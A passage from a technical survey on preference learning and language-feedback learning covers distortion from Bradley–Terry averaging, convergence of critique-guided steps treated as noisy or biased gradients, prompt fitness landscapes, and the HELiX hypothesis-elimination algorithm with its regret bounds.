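Under the last assumption, votes reveal only the ratio between two rewards. Judges would split the same way over rewards of 0.02 and 0.01 as over rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, although the second difference is 40 times as large.

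Near-unanimous votes show little about how much better the preferred answer is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare an answer that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that fixes dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would prefer each corrected answer to the original, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two corrections as equally important. Small errors in extreme frequencies can also change a model's predictions substantially. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers a model that predicts how often A beats B from how each fares against a third answer, C. If C beats B 2% of the time and A beats C 99.99% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat B 99.5% of the time. If A beats C only 98.01% of the time, the prediction falls to 50%.

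If the preference model doesn't fit the judges, even the inferred direction can be wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs preferences among four answers that no set of Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce. On average, the log-odds favour one pair of answers, but the fitted rewards favour the other. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) develops methods that learn a policy without assuming a particular link between reward gaps and judges' votes. These methods maximize reward under a constraint on drift, and they assume that the best policy is among those considered.

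### Averaging over people

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model of a crowd assumes every answer has one fixed value. The model therefore treats disagreement as noise. But customers may disagree because they like different coffee, and a minority with strong preferences can lose a vote even when it would decide the average, as with the customers who wanted warmer coffee.

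Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can lower average utility. Each user has their own utility between 0 and 1 for every option and follows a Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). With a larger β, users more reliably choose the option they prefer. The learner sees one comparison from each of an unlimited number of users. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it learns.

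They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

which is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10.

The proof uses two groups of users. For example, let β = 5 and suppose that 20% of customers value a turmeric latte at 1 and every other drink at 0, while the other 80% value the latte at 0 and every other drink at 0.1. The first group chooses the latte over another drink 99% of the time and the second group does so 38% of the time, for a weighted average of about 50%. All other pairs are also ties, so a learner can't identify the latte from the votes, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other drink is 0.08. On a long menu, the learner will almost always guess wrong and end up with a policy that has about 40% of the best policy's average utility.

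This happens because votes understate strong preferences. With β = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 moves a user's choice probability 12 percentage points from an even split. A gap of 1, ten times as large, moves it 49 points, only about four times as far. The worst-case distortion therefore grows as users become more reliable (as β rises). When β is close to zero, votes are nearly proportional to utility gaps and the distortion approaches 1, but the learner needs many more votes.

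| Method | Distortion for large β, no limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning, or DPO | between about β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β, or have no bound |

Nash learning looks for the von Neumann winner, described earlier, among the permitted policies. This winner at least ties with the best policy in votes, so its average utility can be lower by no more than the formula above allows.

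A reward model can do much worse because it compresses all the votes into one score per option. Suppose β = 10 and nearly all users value drink C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in 5,000 values only B. If almost every comparison involves C, B gets a higher score than A because those few users make it beat C slightly more often than A does. This doesn't matter if the policy can serve C. But if the reference almost never serves C and the limit on drift stops the policy from serving it much more often, the policy will choose B over A, even though B's average utility is 0.0002, about 500 times lower than A's.

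More data does not remove these losses, so a policy trained on many comparisons may still serve its users poorly on average. Final evaluations that use comparisons have the same problem. Gölz and colleagues point out that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard fits a single Bradley–Terry model to votes from many kinds of users, so its top-ranked chatbot may be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

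The bounds describe worst cases, and results with real preferences may be better. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. This makes β infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. They also limited drift from a policy that served all four coffees equally often. For the group that fared worst, the best fixed policy for that group beat Nash learning by 28% on average. The best fixed policy beat the untrained policy by only 12%, because training on everyone's votes had raised average utility but lowered it for several groups. Their own method, which uses information about which groups a user belongs to, reduced the worst-off group's gap to 8%. They trained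 all of these methods on comparisons and used the ratings to evaluate the results.

### Averaging over prompts

As in the earlier example with the two halves of the prompts, magnitude also matters when there is only one judge. Suppose a model can solve mathematics problems either directly or by checking its work, and can't tell in advance which problems need checking. On nine problems out of ten, both methods give the right answer, and the judge scores the direct method 0.05 points higher because its answer is shorter. On the tenth, only checking gives the right answer, and the judge scores it 1 point higher. The direct method wins 90% of the comparisons, but checking scores 0.55 points more in total over the ten problems.

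Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that this can happen to any method that learns from comparisons. They model training as learning which of S existing strategies to use for each prompt, with far more prompts than strategies. Even with unlimited noiseless comparisons, there is always an objective for which the learned policy is worse than the best one by a factor on the order of √S. If judges instead choose noisily, in proportion to reward, the factor can be on the order of S.

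In a practical test of this effect, Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the annotator for 50 reasoning problems. It compared pairs of correct answers in which only one answer backtracked to reconsider earlier steps, and it chose the one without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Each of these choices may be reasonable, but a model trained on them would learn to avoid backtracking, which helps on other problems.

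Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure the strength of preferences, which direction leaves out, by asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took annotators roughly 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. They then trained one model to match the stated amounts and another with DPO on the choices alone.

| Result on real judgements | Stated amounts | Choices alone (DPO) |
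|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Same, only differences in style | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 5.9% | 3.8% |

The amounts barely changed how often the model favoured the preferred answer, but they shifted its successes towards cases that people cared about. In a simulation with known rewards, training on the exact reward gaps led to a 50% higher average reward than training on only the signs of those gaps. The two methods also use different loss functions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Both experiments use a score to update the model.

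### Magnitude in words

A written critique can supply some of this information. A critic can call a spelling mistake trivial and a wrong dose dangerous, whereas a comparison would record each correction as one win. In one of the pairs Whitfill and Slocum collected, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A critic could say that it doesn't answer the question at all.

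Words such as "slightly" and "dangerously" have to become numbers before they can be weighed against a drift penalty. The numbers depend on the subject, since slightly too much milk is less serious than slightly too much of a medicine. A numerical rating scale doesn't remove the difficulty because, as Whitfill and Slocum observe, an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1.

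The evidence from graded labels is mixed. Lambert describes how Meta's Llama 2 used the strength of each preference as a margin m in the reward model's loss, which became

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training pushes the scores further apart when the preference is strong. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as training data grew. When Whitfill and Slocum had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge which prompts were important, the model trained on stated amounts again did better, by 3 percentage points. This suggests that a language model's judgments of importance partly match what people would pay for, but it doesn't test whether the model interprets "slightly" the same way on every prompt.

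If a developer uses "dangerously" to give a correction more weight, a score enters the update even though the critic never wrote a number.

### When an order is enough

An ordinal signal is enough to find the best option if the judge compares everything that matters, including the drawbacks. For example, a café can ask customers whether they prefer the ordinary cup at $3 or the better one at $3.50. Similarly, perfect comparisons between whole policies would be enough if the judge took drift into account.

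It also helps if actions have predictable results. A robot that knows only how three outcomes rank can choose the best one it can reach with certainty. It can't decide between the middle outcome and a 50/50 chance of the best or the worst unless someone compares those two options directly. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between such gambles determine the relative sizes of reward gaps, though not their overall scale.

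Magnitude matters less if every success is worth the same, as when a program either passes its tests or fails. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in such cases judges should declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better, so that small differences in style don't count as wins. Magnitude also matters less when users agree. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if nearly all members of a group share a favourite and the limit on drift allows the policy to choose it, the distortion for that group approaches 1 as the number of comparisons grows.

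When none of these conditions holds, a few scores can make up for much of what comparisons leave out. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that combines rankings with a number of scores proportional to log²S. That many scores is enough to keep the distortion below a constant, regardless of the number of strategies.

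## When a critique works like a gradient

When a learner turns a critique into a step, that step has a direction and a length, like a gradient step. Lee and colleagues use this similarity to estimate how many critiques a learner needs. Proposition 1 of their Feedback Descent paper gives conditions under which steps guided by critiques approach the best value of J, and shows how much imprecise critiques slow this progress.

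### The number of steps

Let v be the change that a critique suggests at the point θ, which may be a policy's parameters or a numerical description of a text. The learner moves to θ + ηv. Let G be the length of the gradient ∇J(θ), and Δ = J(θ*) − J(θ) the remaining shortfall. The proposition makes four assumptions:

- On average, v equals α∇J(θ) for some fixed α > 0.
- The random part of v has an average squared length of at most σ²G². Here σ measures noise relative to the gradient, not in absolute terms as in earlier sections.
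- J is L-smooth.
- J satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, ½G² ≥ μΔ, for some constant μ > 0.

The PL condition means the slope can be gentle only where there is little left to gain. A dome with a minimum curvature of μ satisfies it, and so can a ridge whose highest points are all equally good. A landscape with a second, lower peak violates it, because the slope at that peak is zero even though there is still more to gain.

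The proof starts from smoothness, which ensures that a step raises J by at least η∇J · v − (L/2)η²‖v‖². The first term averages ηαG². The average of ‖v‖² is the squared length of the mean plus the noise, which is at most (α² + σ²)G². Therefore

expected gain ≥ [ηα − (L/2)η²(α² + σ²)] G²

The bracket is largest at η = α/(L(α² + σ²)), where the guaranteed gain is α²G²/(2L(α² + σ²)). Since G² is at least 2μΔ,

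expected new shortfall ≤ [1 − (μ/L) · α²/(α² + σ²)] Δ

Every step thus removes at least a fixed share of the shortfall on average. Reducing it from Δ₀ to ε takes at most about

(L/μ) · (α² + σ²)/α² · ln(Δ₀/ε)

steps. The middle factor is 1 for an exact gradient. For critiques with α = 0.5 and σ = 2, it is (0.25 + 4)/0.25 = 17. If L/μ = 10, an exact gradient needs at most 47 steps to cut the shortfall 100-fold, and these critiques need 783.

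Only the ratio σ/α matters. If a critic always suggests exactly half the gradient, the learner can double its step size and make the same progress as with the exact gradient. But the learner has to know α and σ to choose the step size. In the example, the best step size is about 0.12/L, and the guarantee no longer holds above 0.24/L. A learner that used 1/L, which suits an exact gradient, might lower J on average.

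Averaging 16 critiques before each step would reduce the number of steps needed to match one exact gradient step from 17 to 2. It would also raise the number of critiques from 17 to 32, so averaging, like majority voting on signs, makes sense mainly when critics can work at the same time.

### Critiques of a single attribute

Few critiques cover every parameter. Suppose that each one gives the slope for a single parameter, picked at random from d. The learner changes only that parameter and multiplies its slope by d so that the mean of v is ∇J. Then α = 1, and the average of ‖v‖² is dG², so σ² = d − 1. Training takes d times as many steps as with full gradients, or five times as many for a coffee machine with five settings. Asking for d slopes before each step reduces the total number of queries by at most a small constant factor.

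A customer is more likely to mention the worst fault than a random one. Suppose the slope for temperature is 0.4 and the other four are 0.1 each. Temperature then contributes 0.16 of the total G² of 0.2. Changing the temperature alone therefore guarantees 80% of the gain from a full gradient step. If all five slopes were equal, changing the temperature alone would guarantee only 20%.

This customer breaks the proposition's first assumption, because the average suggestion does not point along the gradient. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) give a theory that covers such cases in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*. They also trained an image classifier using only 1% of the gradient's entries at each step. With the largest entries, the classifier eventually reached the same error as with the full gradient. Choosing entries at random slowed training much more than choosing the largest.

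### Roughly the right direction

A learner can improve by following suggestions that consistently deviate from the gradient, as long as they point uphill. Suppose v is always within an angle φ of the gradient, where φ is less than 90°. A step of length G cos φ/L in the direction of v then raises J by at least G² cos²φ/(2L), so the bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of 1/cos²φ. This factor is 4 for 60°, 33 for 80° and about 3,300 for 89°.

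Ajalloeian and Stich assume that the squared length of the bias is at most mG², where G is the length of the gradient, and their method converges for any m below 1. A direction within an angle φ of the gradient, scaled to length G cos φ, satisfies this bound with m = sin²φ.

Under Proposition 1, individual critiques can point downhill as long as their errors cancel out on average. The angle condition requires every critique to point uphill, but the errors can persist. For example, a critic who is always 60° off to the same side violates the first assumption of Proposition 1, but if the PL condition holds, a learner with suitable steps still reaches the best value.

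A critique that gives only a direction leaves G unknown, and steps of a fixed length s are guaranteed to help only while G exceeds Ls/(2 cos φ). A line search like Richtárik and Mahran's avoids this problem, but it needs a comparison to choose the step length.

### Where progress stops

Proposition 1 assumes that the noise shrinks in proportion to the gradient's length, which is a stronger assumption than bounded noise. If σ = 2 and the gradient's length falls from 1 to 0.01, the typical size of the noise must fall from 2 to 0.02. At the best point the gradient is zero, so the critic must suggest no change. A critic who always finds something to change violates this assumption, even if the suggestions cancel out on average.

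Ajalloeian and Stich allow for both constant noise and bias. In the simplest version of their model, the suggestion is ∇J + b + n, where the bias b has a length of at most ζ. The noise n averages zero and has an average squared length of at most σ₀². Let w = ∇J + b. If η is at most 1/L, smoothness gives

expected gain ≥ η(∇J · w − ½‖w‖²) − (L/2)η²σ₀²

Multiplying out the bracket leaves ½(G² − ‖b‖²). The guaranteed gain is therefore at least (η/2)(G² − ζ²) − (L/2)η²σ₀², which is no longer positive once the gradient is as short as the bias. With the PL condition,

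expected new shortfall ≤ (1 − ημ)Δ + (η/2)ζ² + (L/2)η²σ₀²

The first term shrinks the shortfall and the other two add to it. They balance at

floor = ζ²/(2μ) + ηLσ₀²/(2μ)

The table shows the floor for L = 1, μ = 0.1, ζ = 0.1 and σ₀ = 1.

| Step size η | Floor from bias | Floor from noise | Total | Shrinkage per step (ημ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
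| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.01% |

Smaller steps reduce the error that remains because of noise, but they slow learning. A learner can start with large steps and gradually shorten them, so that noise eventually stops mattering. No step size removes the remaining error caused by bias.

Suppose the town likes its coffee at 60°C, and average enjoyment falls by 0.05(x − 60)² at any other temperature x. The true slope is 0.1(60 − x). If a critic's suggestions are always 0.1 below the true slope, they reach zero at 59°C. The learner stops there with a shortfall of 0.05, which is the floor in the table. With twice the bias, it stops at 58°C and the shortfall is four times as large.

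Bias can do more damage when the PL condition fails. Ajalloeian and Stich describe a loss that rises with a constant slope of 1 away from its minimum. If the reported slope is always too low by 2, the learner receives a slope of −1 and moves further from the minimum at every step. Ajalloeian and Stich leave open whether a modified update could prevent this.

Comparing each candidate with the current best would at least stop the learner from getting worse. Feedback Descent makes this comparison, although in Proposition 1 the learner accepts every step. Suppose the biased critic advises a learner that starts at 61°C and makes small changes. The learner cools the coffee to about 60°C, and an accurate judge then rejects anything cooler. But a learner that starts at 55°C still stops at 59°C, because the critic suggests nothing warmer.

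Some papers on language feedback assume that the feedback has the required accuracy. *VORTEX* (2025), a method in which a language model adjusts a planner's reward, assumes that verbal feedback estimates a gradient with bounded variance and either no bias or a bounded one. The paper calls this its most critical assumption and says the bias should vanish. By the formula above, if the bias is only bounded, convergence is guaranteed only to a floor. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) assumes smooth objectives, random errors that average to zero, and steps that shrink at a suitable rate. Its updates also use rewards, so its convergence result does not show that critiques can replace them.

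### Flat stretches in a policy's objective

The PL condition can fail even for a policy as simple as the one-parameter coffee machine from the first section, which earns 1 for a cool cup and 0 for a hot one. If the machine serves a cool cup with probability p, the slope of J is p(1 − p) and the shortfall is 1 − p. The PL condition then requires μ to be at most ½p²(1 − p). This bound is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.00005 at p = 0.01. It goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so no positive μ satisfies the condition at every value of the parameter.

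Without the PL condition, adding up the gains over T steps still shows that the average of G² is at most 2LΔ₀(1 + σ²/α²)/T. The noisy critiques in the example still raise this bound by a factor of 17. But, as with signs and comparisons, this guarantees only that training reaches a nearly flat point, such as a coffee machine that almost never serves a cool cup.

The smoothness constant L is a problem too, because the number of steps is proportional to it. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the objective it studies is smooth, but finds the resulting L too large for a meaningful convergence rate. Its main theorems instead assume a smaller L.

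### Smoothness in text

The distance between two points is clear for policy parameters, but Nie and colleagues note that text has no predefined notion of a step. People may judge how far apart two prompts are by their meaning, but in the worst case the distance is arbitrary. No text is halfway between "hot" and "cold" the way 60 is halfway between 50 and 70. Smoothness as defined for J(θ) therefore does not apply directly to text until someone represents the text numerically.

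The choice of distance matters because an edit's size can be a poor guide to its effect. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes such as typos and odd spacing lowered accuracy by several points, even for the largest models tested. Paraphrases by a language model did less harm and sometimes helped. If distance counts changed characters, a typo is a much smaller step than a paraphrase but has a larger effect. Measuring distance by meaning makes the paraphrase a small step, but makes the typo an even smaller one.

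Researchers therefore test a weaker property, whether similar prompts tend to score similarly. They usually measure similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar lists. Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, tested this on prompts that ask a model to find errors in statements. One set of 1,024 prompts used a single template, with one prompt for every combination of ten error types to look for. Accuracy became steadily less similar as the distance between prompts grew, as it would on a smooth landscape. In another set of 1,000 prompts, chosen to be as varied as possible, accuracy was most strongly correlated between prompts a moderate distance apart, not between the closest ones.

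The landscape for the same task thus looked smooth or rugged depending on how Hintze generated the prompts. The smoother landscape is weak support for improving prompts in small steps, because nearly all the prompts in that set had an accuracy of around 50%, so moving from one to another would usually improve accuracy very little.

How well a critique works as a gradient may also depend on the task. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart two prompts must be before the accuracy of one no longer helps to predict that of the other. This distance was about four times as large for labelling financial terms as for writing financial formulas or operating apps. They suggest that a rule that clears up one confusion between financial labels also helps with related labels. But the distance did not determine which search method worked best, since it was the same for the formula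 and app tasks and different methods worked best on each.

The PL condition also looks doubtful for text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, mapped programs that language models wrote and revised on six algorithm design tasks, and found rugged landscapes with many peaks. Following good local advice may therefore lead to a program that no small change can improve, even though a very different program would be better.

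*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether feedback works like a gradient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised a prompt using feedback on its answers to science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic problems. In some runs, the researchers based the feedback on wrong answer keys. Feedback that worked like a gradient should then have made the prompt worse, but test accuracy did not drop significantly. Ten passes through the training questions also gave about the same training accuracy as one, whereas gradient training would normally keep fitting those questions more closely.

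Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly produced general advice, such as reasoning step by step, which helps regardless of the answers in the key. In one run on the logic puzzles, a critic wrongly treated a puzzle as having a definite answer, and the revised prompt included an instruction never to accept "unknown". Even so, accuracy rose, because the model had been giving that answer too often. The experiments used one model and could miss modest effects, especially in the settings with only five runs. Still, they suggest that a prompt's improvement is poor evidence that the critiques estimated a gradient.

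Lee and colleagues do not claim this for their own method. They describe textual feedback as approximate and sometimes contradictory, and say their theory offers "motivation rather than rigorous guarantees" for text. The evidence that their method works therefore has to come from their experiments.

### What scores alone can do

Lee and colleagues contrast the proposition with two lower bounds for learners that receive only values of J. Both bounds grow exponentially with d and use the dome-shaped function J(θ) = J(θ*) − (μ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² within a distance R of its peak.

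The first bound is for grid search, which tries points at regular intervals. A point is good enough if its distance from the peak is at most √(2ε/μ). To guarantee that the grid contains such a point wherever the peak lies, balls of this radius around the grid points must cover the whole region. Comparing volumes shows that this takes at least

(μR²/(2ε))^(d/2)

points. The paper prints a larger bound, but its proof supports only this one. Since μR²/2 is the largest possible shortfall, reducing it 100-fold in ten dimensions takes at least 100⁵, or ten billion, points.

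The second bound applies to picking N points at random in d dimensions and keeping the best. The average shortfall falls only in proportion to N^(−2/d), so halving it takes 2^(d/2) times as many points. This factor is 32 in ten dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in 100.

Neither method uses earlier values to choose which point to try next. A learner that does can find the peak of this dome in ten dimensions from 21 exact values. It measures J at its current point and a short distance to either side along each of the ten axes. These values determine every slope and the curvature, so the learner can then reach the peak in one step.

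The exponential bounds therefore do not show that learning from scores is exponentially slower than learning from critiques. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) proves that methods using only values usually need at most d times as many iterations as standard gradient methods. Lee and colleagues cite a later version of this work for the claim that such methods slow down exponentially. Even methods using only comparisons avoid an exponential slowdown on smooth domes, as the d√A rate showed. Exponential bounds do apply to objectives with too little structure, but variants of Chewi's theorem also hold for methods that use gradients.

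A critique that conveys the whole gradient can thus replace about d scores, but an imprecise one replaces fewer. Estimating a gradient takes d + 1 exact scores, whereas matching one exact gradient step takes 17 critiques with α = 0.5 and σ = 2. With five coffee attributes, the learner therefore needs fewer scores (6) than critiques (17). With a thousand parameters, it needs 1,001 scores, about 59 times the number of critiques. Noise in the scores would shift the comparison further towards critiques, because a learner needs many more noisy scores than noisy gradients to reach high accuracy.

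For text, the right value of d is uncertain. A prompt may contain thousands of tokens, but Zhu and colleagues argue that only a few choices matter, such as which instructions and examples to include. If they are right, good critiques save far fewer queries than they would if every token mattered.

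## Critiques as evidence that rules out hypotheses

A critique can help a learner even where "a small step uphill" has no clear meaning. If a customer says "I can't drink milk", the barista can rule out every milky drink at once, however different those drinks are. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this use of critiques in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Their learner keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those the critiques contradict. It needs no gradient or smoothness. The half-space cuts in the robot studies worked similarly, except that every hypothesis was a list of weights rather than any text.

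The setting is called learning from language feedback, a name that comes from the LLF-Bench paper. In each round t, the learner takes an action A_t from a finite set, such as one of the possible answers to a question, and receives a text O_t. The action also earns a reward r*(A_t) between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. Regret, which was an average in coactive learning, is here the total shortfall from always taking the best action:

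Regret(T) = Σ (R_max − E[r*(A_t)])

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The policy improves because the set of hypotheses shrinks, while the parameters of any language model involved stay fixed.

### Three assumptions

A hypothesis η describes the task completely enough to determine the reward r_η(a) of every action a and the feedback f_η(a) that the action would receive. The true hypothesis must be among the candidates. Xu and colleagues then make three assumptions.

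The first is that the learner can work out the rewards a hypothesis implies. Given the hypothesis "this customer likes coffee at 60°C and can't stand it much hotter", a barista can tell that a cup at 60°C would score well and one at 90°C badly, without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. A language model can do this if a developer prompts it to rate an action assuming the hypothesis is true.

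The second is a verifier, which checks a hypothesis η against a critique. It returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, which rates the hypothesis rather than the action. A loss of 0 means that feedback o on action a is consistent with η. If a cup of coffee at 65°C is "too hot", the hypothesis that the customer likes 70°C gets a loss of 1, and the hypothesis that she likes 60°C gets 0. In an example from the paper, a learner bets on a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If it bets on heads and the feedback is "miss", all three hypotheses remain possible. If the feedback adds that the coin seems to favour tails, a suitable verifier can rule out the fair coin, although the reward is the same in both cases.

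The third assumption is that feedback is unbiased, meaning that for every action, no hypothesis has a lower average loss than the true one. Suppose the customer likes 60°C but says "too hot" about a 65°C cup only 70% of the time, and "too cold" otherwise. The true hypothesis then has an average loss of 0.3 and the 70°C hypothesis has 0.7, so the assumption holds. If she were right only 40% of the time, the losses would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner would eventually discard the true hypothesis. With two possible replies like these, the assumption is the same as the condition for learning from signs, that the feedback is right at least half the time.

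### The transfer eluder dimension

How many critiques a learner needs depends on how much each one reveals about rewards. The learner can still learn something from a new action if two hypotheses fit the feedback on every earlier action but predict clearly different rewards for the new one. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action meets this condition, given feedback on the ones before it. When this dimension is small, a few critiques are enough to determine the rewards of all the actions.

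For the formal definition, let e(a; η, η′) be the excess loss of η on action a when η′ is true:

e(a; η, η′) = E[ℓ(a, o, η)] − min over all hypotheses h of E[ℓ(a, o, h)], with o drawn from f_η′(a)

An action a is ε-transfer dependent on a₁, …, a_n if every pair η, η′ with Σ e(a_i; η, η′) ≤ ε² satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. Otherwise it is ε-transfer independent. The ε-transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-transfer independent of the actions before it.

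The definition adapts Russo and Van Roy's (2013) eluder dimension, which measures how hard it is to learn from rewards. It replaces their squared reward differences, (r_η(a_i) − r_η′(a_i))², with the excess losses.

### A hidden solution in five steps

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a reasoning problem. The learner must find a hidden solution of L steps, each with S options, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. With S = 10 and L = 5, there are 100,000 possible solutions. The last two columns of the table come from counting attempts directly, assuming that the feedback is accurate and the learner never repeats a mistake. The averages also assume that all solutions are equally likely.

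| Feedback on an attempt | Dimension, order of growth | S = 10, L = 5 | Attempts, worst case | Attempts, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | S^L | 100,000 | 100,000 | about 50,000 |
| Position of the first mistake | S·L | 50 | 46 | 23.5 |
| Position and correction of the first mistake | L | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 | 2 | about 2 |

A reply of "fail" to the first attempt rules out only that solution. If the reply is instead "step 3 is the first mistake", then steps 1 and 2 are right and the option tried for step 3 is wrong, which leaves 900 solutions. If the critic also gives the correct step 3, 100 solutions are left.

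Most of the reduction in this problem comes from locating the fault, which cuts the worst case from 100,000 attempts to 46. The correction then cuts it to 6. Locating a fault is like saying "the temperature is wrong", which Nie and colleagues class as non-directional. How much each kind of feedback contributes depends on the length of the solution. If the solution has only one step, pointing to that step adds no information beyond "fail", and the whole reduction comes from the correction.

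The two middle rows of the table require a small correction to the definition. As written, the definition allows a different pair of hypotheses for each action in the sequence, which gives both rows a dimension of at least S^(L−1), or 10,000. The table's values hold if the definition also requires one hypothesis in every pair to be the true one. The paper's regret proof uses only such pairs, so the main theorem still holds.

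A separate pass/fail mark for each of the five steps would also shorten the search, to at most ten attempts, because every attempt would test an option at all five steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar gap between two kinds of numerical reward. In their two-step problem, a learner that sees only the total reward needs a number of samples exponential in d, the number of reward parameters. A learner that sees a reward for each step can come within ε of the best policy in about d²/ε² rounds.

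The gap is not universal. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards when a problem has good coverage, which roughly means that one fixed spread of attempts includes the situations any candidate policy would reach. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) likewise finds that step-by-step rewards have no inherent statistical advantage under suitable coverage conditions. Similarly, in the five-step problem, pass/fail rewards are much less of a handicap for a trained model that gets each step right 80% of the time. It solves the problem in about one attempt in three, while a learner that guesses at random solves it once in 100,000 attempts.

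### When critiques are no harder to learn from than rewards

Xu and colleagues prove that learning from critiques is no harder than learning from rewards, by their measure, if the feedback is discriminative. This means that some constant C satisfies

(r_η(a) − r_η′(a))² ≤ C · e(a; η, η′)

for all actions and pairs of hypotheses. In words, whenever two hypotheses disagree about the reward of an action, the feedback on that action must separate them too. The transfer eluder dimension, calculated with the loss multiplied by C, is then at most the ordinary eluder dimension. The proof is short. If past critiques barely separate two hypotheses, the condition ensures that their rewards for those past actions barely differ either. Any sequence of actions that counts towards the first dimension therefore counts towards the second.

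The critique "3 out of 5, and too hot" can meet the condition because it contains a score. A purely directional critique often doesn't, because it leaves out the magnitude. Suppose the customer likes 60°C under two hypotheses, but a 65°C cup is worth 0.8 under one and 0.1 under the other. Both hypotheses predict "too hot", so the critique can't separate them, although their rewards differ by 0.7. If a cup is worth either 1 or 0, however, "too hot", "too cold" and "just right" are sufficient, because "just right" identifies a reward of 1.

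However, the barista in the first case doesn't need the missing number, because 60°C is the best choice under both hypotheses. An algorithm can use this by checking whether the same action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, even if they assign different values to the actions.

### The HELiX algorithm

HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration, includes such a check. In each round the learner

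1. adds up the verifier's loss for every hypothesis over all the critiques so far, and keeps those whose total is within a margin β of the lowest
2. looks for an action that is best under every remaining hypothesis, and takes it if there is one
3. otherwise finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and takes the action that is best under it

Once the learner finds an action in step 2, it can stop exploring. Later critiques only remove hypotheses, so that action is still the best under every hypothesis that remains. If the true hypothesis is among them, regret stops growing.

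Step 3 follows the standard principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. While the true hypothesis remains in the set, the highest predicted reward is at least as high as the best true reward. An action that delivers its predicted reward is therefore as good as the best one available. If the reward falls well short, two surviving hypotheses must have disagreed about that action, and the transfer eluder dimension limits how often this can happen.

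The learner chooses actions using scores it calculates from its own hypotheses. It uses no outside scores or comparisons in the update or the choice of action. Only the final evaluation requires the true reward.

### Why regret grows as T^(3/4)

Let d be the transfer eluder dimension and N the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart to a fine tolerance. Xu and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors in T, the regret of HELiX is at most on the order of

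T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d

Halving the average regret per round therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. Good algorithms that see rewards usually achieve √T regret, so they need only four times as many.

The slower rate comes from the margin in step 1. Noise can make the true hypothesis fit the critiques worse than a false one for a while. If we know only that the loss lies between 0 and 1, the true hypothesis's total loss can exceed a false one's by about √T after T rounds by chance, which is 100 after 10,000 rounds. The margin β must be at least this large to avoid ruling out the true hypothesis, but a margin this large also keeps false hypotheses from being ruled out. The main term of the regret bound is 2√(3dβT), which grows as T^(3/4) when β is proportional to √T. If the margin stayed roughly constant, the term would grow as √T.

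Xu and colleagues prove the faster √T rate for the special case of critiques that contain a score, meaning that a known formula turns each critique into a noisy estimate of the reward. The verifier's loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the reward that the hypothesis predicts. Loss from wrong predictions then accumulates too fast for noise to obscure, so a small margin is safe.

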